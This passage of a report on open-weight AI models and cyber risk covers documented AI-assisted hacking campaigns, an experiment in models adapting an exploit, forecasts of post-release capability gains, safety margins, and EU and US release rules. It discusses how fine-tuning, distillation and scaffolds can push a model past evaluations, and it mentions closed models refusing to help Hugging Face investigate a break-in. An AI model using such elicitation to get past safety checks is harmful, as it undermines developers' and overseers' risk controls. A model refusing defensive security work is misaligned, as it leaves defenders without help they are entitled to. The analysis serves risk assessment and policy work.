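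Less is known about the people who exploited the flaws. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that attackers used PHP2Shell to take control of 24 firewalls. Dream Research, which discovered the campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. This evidence does not link the attack to an open model.

An experiment by the security company Hacktron suggests one reason. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a new target. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 had not managed to attack the remote target after more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step. The experiment tested only one task, and Moonshot had removed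 cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. A better scaffold might also have changed the result.

Open models can find serious software flaws. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in a real attack.

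A few weeks before the disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April because of its hacking ability, had been open-weight. He claimed that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and he saw little evidence that much had changed in the month or more since its weights became public. On 30 October, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period of repairs.

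His comparison of the two models has some support. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. But a month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because reports can appear more than a month after an attack. The 25 Cairn operations took place in August and September, and Help Net Security's report on them appeared on 12 November. Those attackers used older models than GLM-5.3, so their results don't settle the question either.

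### What incident reports miss

A developer receives no record of how its model is used on someone else's computer. Investigators found the Hermes and Cairn campaigns because their operators had exposed files or control pages, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers. They may also over-represent conspicuous attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that current attack scaffolds "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, and warns that later ones may be stealthier.

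Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to identify the model used. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion into its systems, it did not know whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open one. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's closed models, including one that OpenAI had not released. In the Hermes case, Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that researchers could not confirm how the hacker had used OpenAI's Codex because the hacker had turned off its conversation log. A single attack may also involve several models. Deepwatch describes attackers who planned with DeepSeek V4 Pro and had Claude Code carry out the commands, and ARTEX can switch providers automatically when one reaches its usage limit.

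A report that an attacker used an open model doesn't prove that the attacker downloaded its weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and Fagerland's estimate of the hacker's bill suggests that the hacker paid for a hosted service. Withholding the weights would not have prevented that use, although the company hosting the model could have monitored it or closed the account.

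Retraining is probably the hardest change to detect. Investigators may be able to identify the scaffold from the pattern of requests in a victim's logs, but the logs don't contain the model's weights. If a well-funded group had privately retrained a model for hacking, its attacks might look much like those of a group using the original model with better tools. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't establish how common such models are. They may be rare, since attackers who succeed with weak passwords and old flaws have little reason to pay for retraining.

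## Estimating how far capability may still rise

A developer can't take back its weights after publishing them, so it has to forecast their future capabilities before release. Reports of past attacks don't show what the weights will be able to do next year. Existing forecasts rely heavily on guesswork, though researchers mostly say where they guessed.

### What "safe at release" would have to mean

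A precise claim of safety needs four things: a dangerous task that evaluators can score, a score *D* that counts as dangerous, a date *T* until which the claim should hold, and an attacker's budget *B*. Let *S*(*m*) be the score that the weights reach with method *m*, where a method is a complete recipe of further training, tools, scaffold and number of attempts. The model is safe at release if:

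*S*(*m*) < *D* for every method *m* that exists by date *T* and costs no more than *B*

The highest of these scores is the model's effective capability at date *T*.

A release-day test gives *S*(*m*) for the few methods the developer tried. If any score reaches *D*, the model is unsafe. If none does, the developer knows only that effective capability is at least as high as the best score. Trying more methods can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

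Some of the missing methods already exist, such as training a model specially for a dangerous task. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complains that companies rarely test versions trained this way, and that only OpenAI had committed to doing so. Other methods don't exist yet. One reader of the essay replied that nobody has created the most capable version of a model by the time its developer releases it.

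Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a test can set an upper limit on the risk if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they represent. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. When methods improve, a company that keeps its weights private can repeat the test and respond. For published weights, the testers would have to represent everyone who will work on machine learning up to a given date, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can arrange that.

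Scher, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can put a firm upper limit on how capable today's models could become. He imagines giving a strong team four years and a tenth of the compute used for pretraining to make today's best models automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people he knows of who worry about AI would expect the team to fail, but he sees no way to prove it. Researchers move to a new base model in about a year, and he thinks the last models they explored thoroughly were the BERT family from 2018, which thousands of researchers worked on for years.

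Scher shows how little anyone has tested, but doesn't show that large hidden gains are likely. Attackers also move to newer models, so much of an old model's potential may never be used.

A developer could settle for a probability. One contributor to the discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers strict guarantees against future methods unachievable, but thinks evaluators could forecast a range. They would then treat a model as dangerous if the top of that range, say its 95% upper bound, crossed the threshold. The claim becomes:

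probability that effective capability reaches *D* by date *T* ≤ 5%

The 5% is a decision about how much risk to accept, and no experiment can supply it.

### The safety margin

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" in 2023. They recommended that evaluators test a model with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and take protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Evaluators could create this buffer by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass to meet the threshold. The paper's example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

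A 10% rule allows for repeated attempts, but it misses tasks that the model always fails on release day and can later solve with a new method.

Davidson and colleagues do not say how large the buffer should be. They suggest a company might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and blocks risky enhancements. Nobody can do that with downloaded weights, so an open-weight model needs a larger buffer than a closed model with the same score.

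### An invented example

In an invented example, a model would reach the danger threshold if its developer had used 12 times as much training compute. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 leaves it short by a factor of 2.4. If a second enhancement of the same size multiplies with the first, the combined gain is 25, about twice what the model needs to reach the threshold.

The two enhancements may overlap, however. Applied to this example, the formula that Lifland and colleagues used to allow for overlap gives:

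total gain = 5 × 5^*M* × 5^(*M*²) × …

If *M* is 1, the gains multiply fully, and if it is 0, the second enhancement adds nothing. With two enhancements, the model crosses the threshold when *M* is above about 0.54.

| *M* | Two enhancements | Three enhancements | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 | at most 10 |
| 0.45 | 10.3 | 14.3 | at most 19 |
| 0.6 | 13.1 | 23.4 | at most 56 |
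| 0.8 | 18.1 | 50.8 | at most 3,125 |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | no limit |

At 0.6, the value Lifland and colleagues preferred, two enhancements are just enough to take the model over the threshold. At 0.45 it takes three, and at 0.3, the lowest value they thought defensible, no number of enhancements would be enough. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the effect of each enhancement alone and still disagree about whether to publish the model.

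### What is known about how gains combine

In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the best evidence that gains overlap comes from Google's Minerva. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, fine-tuning gave an estimated gain of 5, and adding a majority vote raised it only to 6. Lifland and colleagues estimated from other models that voting alone gave a gain of about 1.7 on the same benchmark. If the two gains had multiplied, the total would have been about 8.5.

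The same vote raised the total from 5 to 12 on a broader science test and from 67 to 2,400 on university course problems. Such differences make it unlikely that one value of *M* fits all tasks, even if the largest figures are unreliable.

Other cases give mixed evidence on whether the gains from combined techniques multiply. AlphaCode's six techniques together gave a gain of only a factor of 6, while the gains from the agent methods LATS and ReAct seemed to multiply fully. Lifland and colleagues also looked at FireAct, which fine-tunes a model to work as an agent. Adding it to ReAct raised the estimated gain on HotpotQA from 4 to 19. This shows that a second technique can still help a lot, but they had no figure for the fine-tuning without ReAct, so it is unclear whether the two gains multiply.

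Some techniques in the experiments described earlier interfered with each other, and others worked only in combination. Wei and colleagues' security agent benefited less from repeated attempts after ten passes of self-training. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, fine-tuning combined with access to relevant text defeated models that had a defence against each.

These cases suggest looking at which failure each technique fixes. Two ways of choosing among finished answers fix much the same failure, so their gains should overlap. A tool and the training to use it may be valuable together even if each is nearly useless alone. Testing the few pairs of techniques that seem most likely to help each other would be more informative for a developer than a general estimate of *M*.

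### A forecast of the total

Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of how much a published or stolen model would improve as new enhancements appeared in March 2024, as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They dated each technique and fitted a line to the combined gain. The gain rose tenfold a year, with a range of about 4-fold to 40-fold for other values of *M*.

At those rates, the invented model's 12-fold gap would close in 13 months, with a range of 8 to 22 months. The precision is misleading, because nearly every step involved guesses. For instance, web browsing seemed to be worth about 20 on question answering, and Lifland and colleagues counted two-fifths of that, or 8, for the average task. They included only techniques that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made an answer at most 100 times as expensive, limits they call "very arbitrary". They chose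 0.6 for *M* partly by trying several combinations and seeing which totals looked right.

Some of the trend's growth also came from researchers using more computation on enhancements over time. On the other hand, the list left out techniques whose gains nobody could quantify. Lifland and colleagues assumed that these errors roughly cancelled out.

Another difficulty is that their data came from many models, while the question is about one fixed set of weights. They expected returns on a single model to diminish and perhaps reach a ceiling. They point out that enhancing GPT-2 to match GPT-4 at competitive programming would be practically impossible, though they put the gap at less than a factor of 10,000 in compute. A trend line rising tenfold a year would reach that factor in four years. The forecast may be useful as a rough warning about the next year or so, but it shouldn't be extended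 much further.

### Quick and thorough elicitation

METR (2024) measured success rates rather than compute multiples. It wanted to estimate how much a modest extra effort at elicitation would add, so that evaluators could choose a margin. It built a series of agents on versions of GPT-4 and tested them on 195 fairly easy tasks that it had not used to develop them. The tasks included setting up a simple web server, fixing a faulty one, and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

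| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pretraining only, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 with OpenAI's post-training up to June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

METR's improvements included better prompts and more tools. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as much, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable if it has already been competently trained to work as an agent.

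A developer might use this result to set a margin of 8 points. But if the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, so a cautious developer would set the margin at about 16.

METR gives reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It had favoured tasks that GPT-4 agents could sometimes solve, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained-only model, so OpenAI's contribution may look too large. But the tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in areas it had not trained for. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised training. This last reason matters most here, because someone with an open-weight model has no such restriction.

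In its guidelines for evaluators, METR estimates that a small, experienced team could elicit a model's capabilities reasonably well within a month. The team looks for easily fixed failures and corrects them during the tests. It will overestimate the model if it mistakes real weaknesses for easily fixed ones, and underestimate it if it misses failures that could be fixed. Even an experienced evaluator can fail to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities. After testing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

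More recent evidence also suggests that replacing a good scaffold with a different one brings little gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Neither agent did better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This result depends on the original scaffold being good, though. On ARC-AGI-3, switching to a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning added 45 points.

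A margin of 8 or even 16 points would have been far too small for some open-weight models. Distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on twelve tests by 31 points, using a teacher model that did not exist when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was released. By contrast, OpenAI's specialised biology training added less than 5 points to gpt-oss's score on every test. These studies used different tests, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the right margin can vary between models.

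### Reasons to expect smaller or larger gains

Heavy post-training by a developer leaves outsiders fewer easy gains, but only from the methods the developer used. Distillation greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even though the model had already been through post-training.

Elicitation can't bring out facts that the weights don't contain, and O'Brien and colleagues found such gaps hard to fill by fine-tuning. These gaps are the best reason to expect a lasting limit on capability, though a model with a search tool can look up the missing facts.

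Large models are also expensive to modify, so most individuals can't afford to modify one the size of Kimi K3. That barrier weakens if a well-funded group publishes a modified version or computation gets cheaper. Davidson and colleagues also note that larger models often gain more from enhancements. Small versions of Toolformer, for instance, struggled to learn to use tools. The models that are most expensive to modify may therefore also improve the most when modified.

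A developer can expect better teachers to appear, but methods that nobody has invented yet are much harder to allow for. Davidson and colleagues thought that majority voting and picking the best of several answers might be one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They expected tools, training data, prompts and agent designs to keep improving. Their fourteen techniques did not include the large-scale reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced nine months later. A margin set by adding up the techniques known in 2023 would not have allowed for it.

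The case for small gains is therefore strongest over a few months, when attackers mostly have methods the developer could have tested. It weakens over longer periods, so a developer's claim needs a larger margin to hold for three years than for six months.

### From a best guess to a margin

In the invented example, suppose a forecaster's middle estimate is that enhancements will be worth a factor of 5 by date *T*, with a 5% chance of more than 30. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding 12 is about 21%. The model would stay below the threshold on the middle estimate, but it fails the 5% test. To pass, it would have to be a factor of 30 below the threshold on release day.

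Better evidence could change the decision without changing the middle estimate. If it lowered the 95% upper bound from 30 to 11, the same model would pass.

One way to get such evidence is to test forecasts on older models. A developer could take weights from two years ago, apply today's methods within the attacker's assumed budget, and check whether the margin it would have chosen at the time was large enough. The tests would have to be hard enough to show a large gain. If the old model already scored 90% on release day, even a very large improvement could add at most 10 points. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that models are reaching the top of tests that were once hard enough, including METR's time-horizon tasks.

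## How release decisions take later gains into account

Forecasts of later gains are too uncertain to settle a release decision, so developers and lawmakers have had to write rules that don't depend on them. Several of these rules require developers to consider more than a model's score on release day, but none specifies how many points to allow for later gains.

### A lower threshold for open weights

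The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 contains the most detailed rules written for open-weight models. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, was helping to write guidance for its own releases.

Tse and colleagues judge a closed model by what it can do as its developer runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but they judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do through fine-tuning. They treat an open-weight model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed model, because more people can modify an open-weight model and nobody can control where they run it.

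Suppose a score of 60 on some test counts as dangerous, and a developer allows 15 points for later gains. An open-weight model that scores 50 on release day would fail, because it could reach 65. A closed model with the same score could pass if its developer can block the modifications that would raise it. The framework doesn't specify the size of the allowance or how to calculate it. It calls for a holistic judgement about where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

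A society's resilience is hard to factor into a release decision. Tse and colleagues say that the same level of capability at release can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. But published weights become available to every society at once, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least resilient one.

Developers should attack their own models before release, give auditors full access to the weights, and consider a wide range of changes, including model editing, merging and distillation. They should then compare the model with the best closed models. A model more capable than those needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, an equally capable model needs standard tests, and a much less capable one needs only lighter checks.

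This last rule could fail as the frontier advances. For example, an open-weight model that matched ChatGPT Agent today might be well behind the best closed models but still count as High in biology under OpenAI's policy.

The framework sorts the results into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights freely. To qualify, the risk must be broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, which is a demanding condition because it covers versions that don't exist yet. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

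### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can assess its model's absolute risk (whether the model could help someone do serious harm) and its marginal risk (how much harm the release would add to what existing models and tools already make possible).

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 mainly to assess absolute risk, and with other open-weight models to assess marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI says it gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights. That reason could also support giving more weight to absolute risk, since a developer that can't correct a mistake has more cause to care about the total harm its model could do.

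OpenAI also acknowledges that it treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. For example, at 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 such chips. If two models of those sizes had equal scores, releasing the smaller one after the larger one would still let many more people use the capability.

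Moonshot has a different standard. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. This is a marginal test, despite the word "absolute", because it compares the model with the best existing models, including closed ones. The level of hacking capability Moonshot may publish therefore rises as the best closed models improve.

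The benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7 on ExploitBench, the test built on recent browser flaws. Three closed models scored between 83 and 100, so K3.1 Pro met Moonshot's standard on that test. But it scored well above the open-weight GLM-5.3, which got 54.4. A model that meets the standard could still greatly help someone who can't get a closed model to cooperate, or who wants to work where nobody is watching.

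According to the same article, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning. If so, removing hacking material from the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned about hacking. The filter may have limited further improvement at hacking, but it would be a weaker defence than leaving the subject out of the training data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

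DeepSeek's policy is to test models without its server guardrails, so the guardrails can't make the weights seem safer than they are. But a developer that only turns off its filters still tests the weights as released. To learn about later gains, it would also have to retrain the model and give it better tools.

### What European law asks of developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The stricter duties include model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, according to Tse and colleagues. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not from the stricter ones. The duties have applied since August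 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter deals with later gains partly through its commitments on elicitation. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more inference-time compute. Their efforts should at least match what realistic misusers could do. For an open-weight model, that should include retraining the weights, since a misuser can do so.

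The code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty, and the code's examples include capability improvements after the assessment, insufficient elicitation, and people getting around the safeguards. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an allowance for the gains described in the earlier sections. But the company chooses the size of the margin, which only has to be appropriate to the risk.

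The Act also has to settle who is responsible once somebody else has changed the model. As Tse and colleagues summarise the rule, a modifier becomes a provider when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a test of computing power. A modifier generally counts as a provider if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

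If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

OpenAI spent 2.1 million GPU-hours training gpt-oss-120b, so a modifier would have to use more than 700,000 GPU-hours on similar chips. At $2 an hour, 700,000 GPU-hours cost $1.4 million. The next table applies the test to cases from earlier sections, using shares of cost where shares of compute aren't available.

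| Change to the model | Approximate share of original training | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|
| A new scaffold or more attempts per task | none | no |
| Most techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues | under 10%, often under 0.1% | no |
| Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, as Epoch AI estimated it | 20% | no |
| $1 million of further training on gpt-oss-120b | 24% | no |
| $2 million of further training on gpt-oss-120b | 48% | yes |

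DeepSeek trained its own base model, so its later work on that model did not raise the question of a new provider. If an outsider had done the same work, they would not have become a provider under the compute test, even though reinforcement learning alone had made the base model far better at competition mathematics. Compute is easy to count and gives a clear rule, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification improves a model, because the methods that use the least compute are often among the most effective.

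The one-third test in the guidelines is indicative, so the Commission could treat a modification that uses less compute as significant. In practice, most people who fine-tune an open-weight model will not be providers of a new one, and people who modify a model to commit a crime are unlikely to comply with a provider's duties even if they have them. The original developer's elicitation and safety margin therefore matter more, because nobody else will have a duty to test most derivatives.

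### California and New York

California came close to making original developers responsible for derivatives of their models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who exceeded that limit and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model.

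SB 1047's limit for modifications was 30% of its threshold for an original model, close to the European fraction. Unlike the European rules, the bill included modifications below that limit in the original developer's legal responsibilities, so a developer planning to publish weights would have needed some estimate of how much cheap fine-tuning could add to the model's capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

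California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires much less. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as a duty to share governance and risk-mitigation practices. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model's compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the covered derivative, and it does not require a safety margin or an estimate of what capabilities outsiders could add to a developer's weights.

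New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The state then rewrote the act to closely follow California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports. Even the earlier version would have covered almost none of the distilled models in this report, because they cost far less than $5 million to make.

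In both states, a developer must disclose how it assesses catastrophic risk but may decide whether the assessment includes later gains. Zhang points out that British and American government bodies have recognised keeping the weights of the most capable models private as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so.

### The argument over marginal risk

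The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that if people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

Supporters add that defenders benefit too. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies had signed by 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full letter.

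The signatories accept that open weights bring "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the government does, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open ones. Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in supports part of this argument. The company used GLM-5.2 after the closed models it tried first refused to help.

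Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout. In a reply for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

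Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories build on open models or sell the chips and hosting that run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Claims about defence also hold better in some fields than in others. A company can patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, though many users will install the patch late. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. Even in cybersecurity, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every weakness, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

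The letter also asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but a company cannot recall published weights, so a demonstrated harm can inform only later release decisions.

A rule that looks only at marginal risk can approve a series of small steps that add up to a dangerous model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test where 60 is dangerous, and each new release beats the previous best by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, so the rule would approve each release, but the seventh would score 61.

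In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI acknowledges that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, and says that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. It expects that even small open models could eventually reach the High level if progress continues. Tse and colleagues make the same argument and ask developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold.

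Gains after release make the problem worse because they also raise the baseline between releases. In the example above, if outsiders improve each model by another 3 points before the next one appears, and the next developer compares its model with the improved version, the score passes 60 at the fourth release. OpenAI retrained only its own model, which made the release look like a larger step than it was. A developer that compares its unmodified model with rival models that outsiders have spent months improving would make its release look like a smaller step than it is.

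Marginal risk also depends on which models count as already available. A closed model that refuses dangerous requests, and whose provider reports suspicious customers, is less useful to an attacker than a model on the attacker's own computer. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This is a fair estimate of the most an attacker could get from o3, but it probably overstates what most attackers do get. Zhang observes that marginal-risk results can mislead because evaluators often can't agree on a baseline.

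Marginal risk is still worth measuring, because a developer who ignores it might withhold a model that adds no risk. It works best alongside an absolute limit that doesn't rise each time a competitor releases a model. The hardest case is a model that exceeds this limit when equally capable open-weight models already exist. Withholding it would achieve little by itself, but a developer might still refuse to make the capability cheaper to run.

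### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer its model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk of misuse and gave vetted security partners access first. It then opened the model to more users and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Staged release helps only if someone can use the time between stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those stages, which gave them at most 11 days, much less than the month METR suggests for eliciting a model's capabilities. They also had fewer tests to choose from because Moonshot hosted the model. TechInformed reports that their overall estimate was less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

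Hosted access also limits testers, who can try prompts, tools and larger budgets but can't retrain the weights unless the developer lets them. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing these risks, along with filtering the training data. A developer could give auditors the weights privately during the first stage. It would also have to be willing to stop at that stage if the results were bad, which is harder once it has announced a publication date.

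Amodei wants governments to require testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Applying the same rule to both open and closed models avoids assuming in advance that one kind is more dangerous. But the same test could underestimate an open-weight model unless the testers also fine-tune it. Amodei acknowledges that such a system would have to be global to work and would need China's agreement.

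Even a well-run test assumes something about the attacker. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. This would work like the plans that medical researchers register before a trial. It would stop a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing a score it didn't like, and would let readers compare results between companies. OpenAI described its imagined attacker in some detail but kept its thresholds private, so readers could check only part of its reasoning.

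A staged release gives testers more time to find a problem, but their results still can't prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Testing again after release

Developers can repeat their tests as new methods appear. Tse and colleagues want a new evaluation whenever a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or form of release changes materially. These triggers suit a developer preparing its next version. For weights already public, developers should also retest when a stronger teacher model or a better scaffold appears, or every few months.

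Kimi K3 shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Moonshot published K3's weights in the summer of 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company released the successor's weights in early November. Moonshot trained K3 further and changed part of its architecture, according to IT之家. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, put K3 0.9% above the average model and K3.1 Pro 5.1% above it. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, far above the 32% that the two government institutes measured for K3, but the testers and settings differed, so the gap does not measure what training added.

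Moonshot has expertise, data and computing power that few outsiders can match, so this result is close to what an upper-tier attacker could achieve. But a July assessment of K3 gives little evidence of what a team like that could make of the same weights by November. To find out, a regulator would have to test K3 again after further training.

Repeated tests need consistent settings. In an independent audit, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 both on Moonshot's hosted service, with reasoning and a filter switched on, and by running the published weights elsewhere with neither. The results differed so much that he considered single scores too unstable to guide policy. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered. A developer that retests a model with a new scaffold should also repeat the test with the old one, or it won't know whether a higher score came from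 the new scaffold or from another change in the set-up.

If a retest shows that a published model has become dangerous, the developer can remove the download page, ask other hosting sites to take down copies and the worst derivatives, and restrict the version on its own servers. The UK AI Security Institute suggests publishing a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner. That might work for ordinary users, who prefer newer models anyway, but an attacker has no reason to switch to a safer one. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to the wider ecosystem.

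Early warning may be the most valuable of these responses. If a developer finds that a new scaffold lets its year-old model exploit a certain kind of software flaw, it can tell software makers privately before attackers discover the same thing. A warning could also prompt companies that make synthetic DNA to tighten their checks on orders. Warnings protect people only if a defence exists and there is time to put it in place.

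Retesting a released model can also affect whether its developer releases the next one. A developer that allowed 10 points for later gains and then measured 25 would know that its margin was too small, and could hold back a successor it would otherwise have released. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such results unless they release a new or substantially modified model, so other companies may never learn from the mistake.
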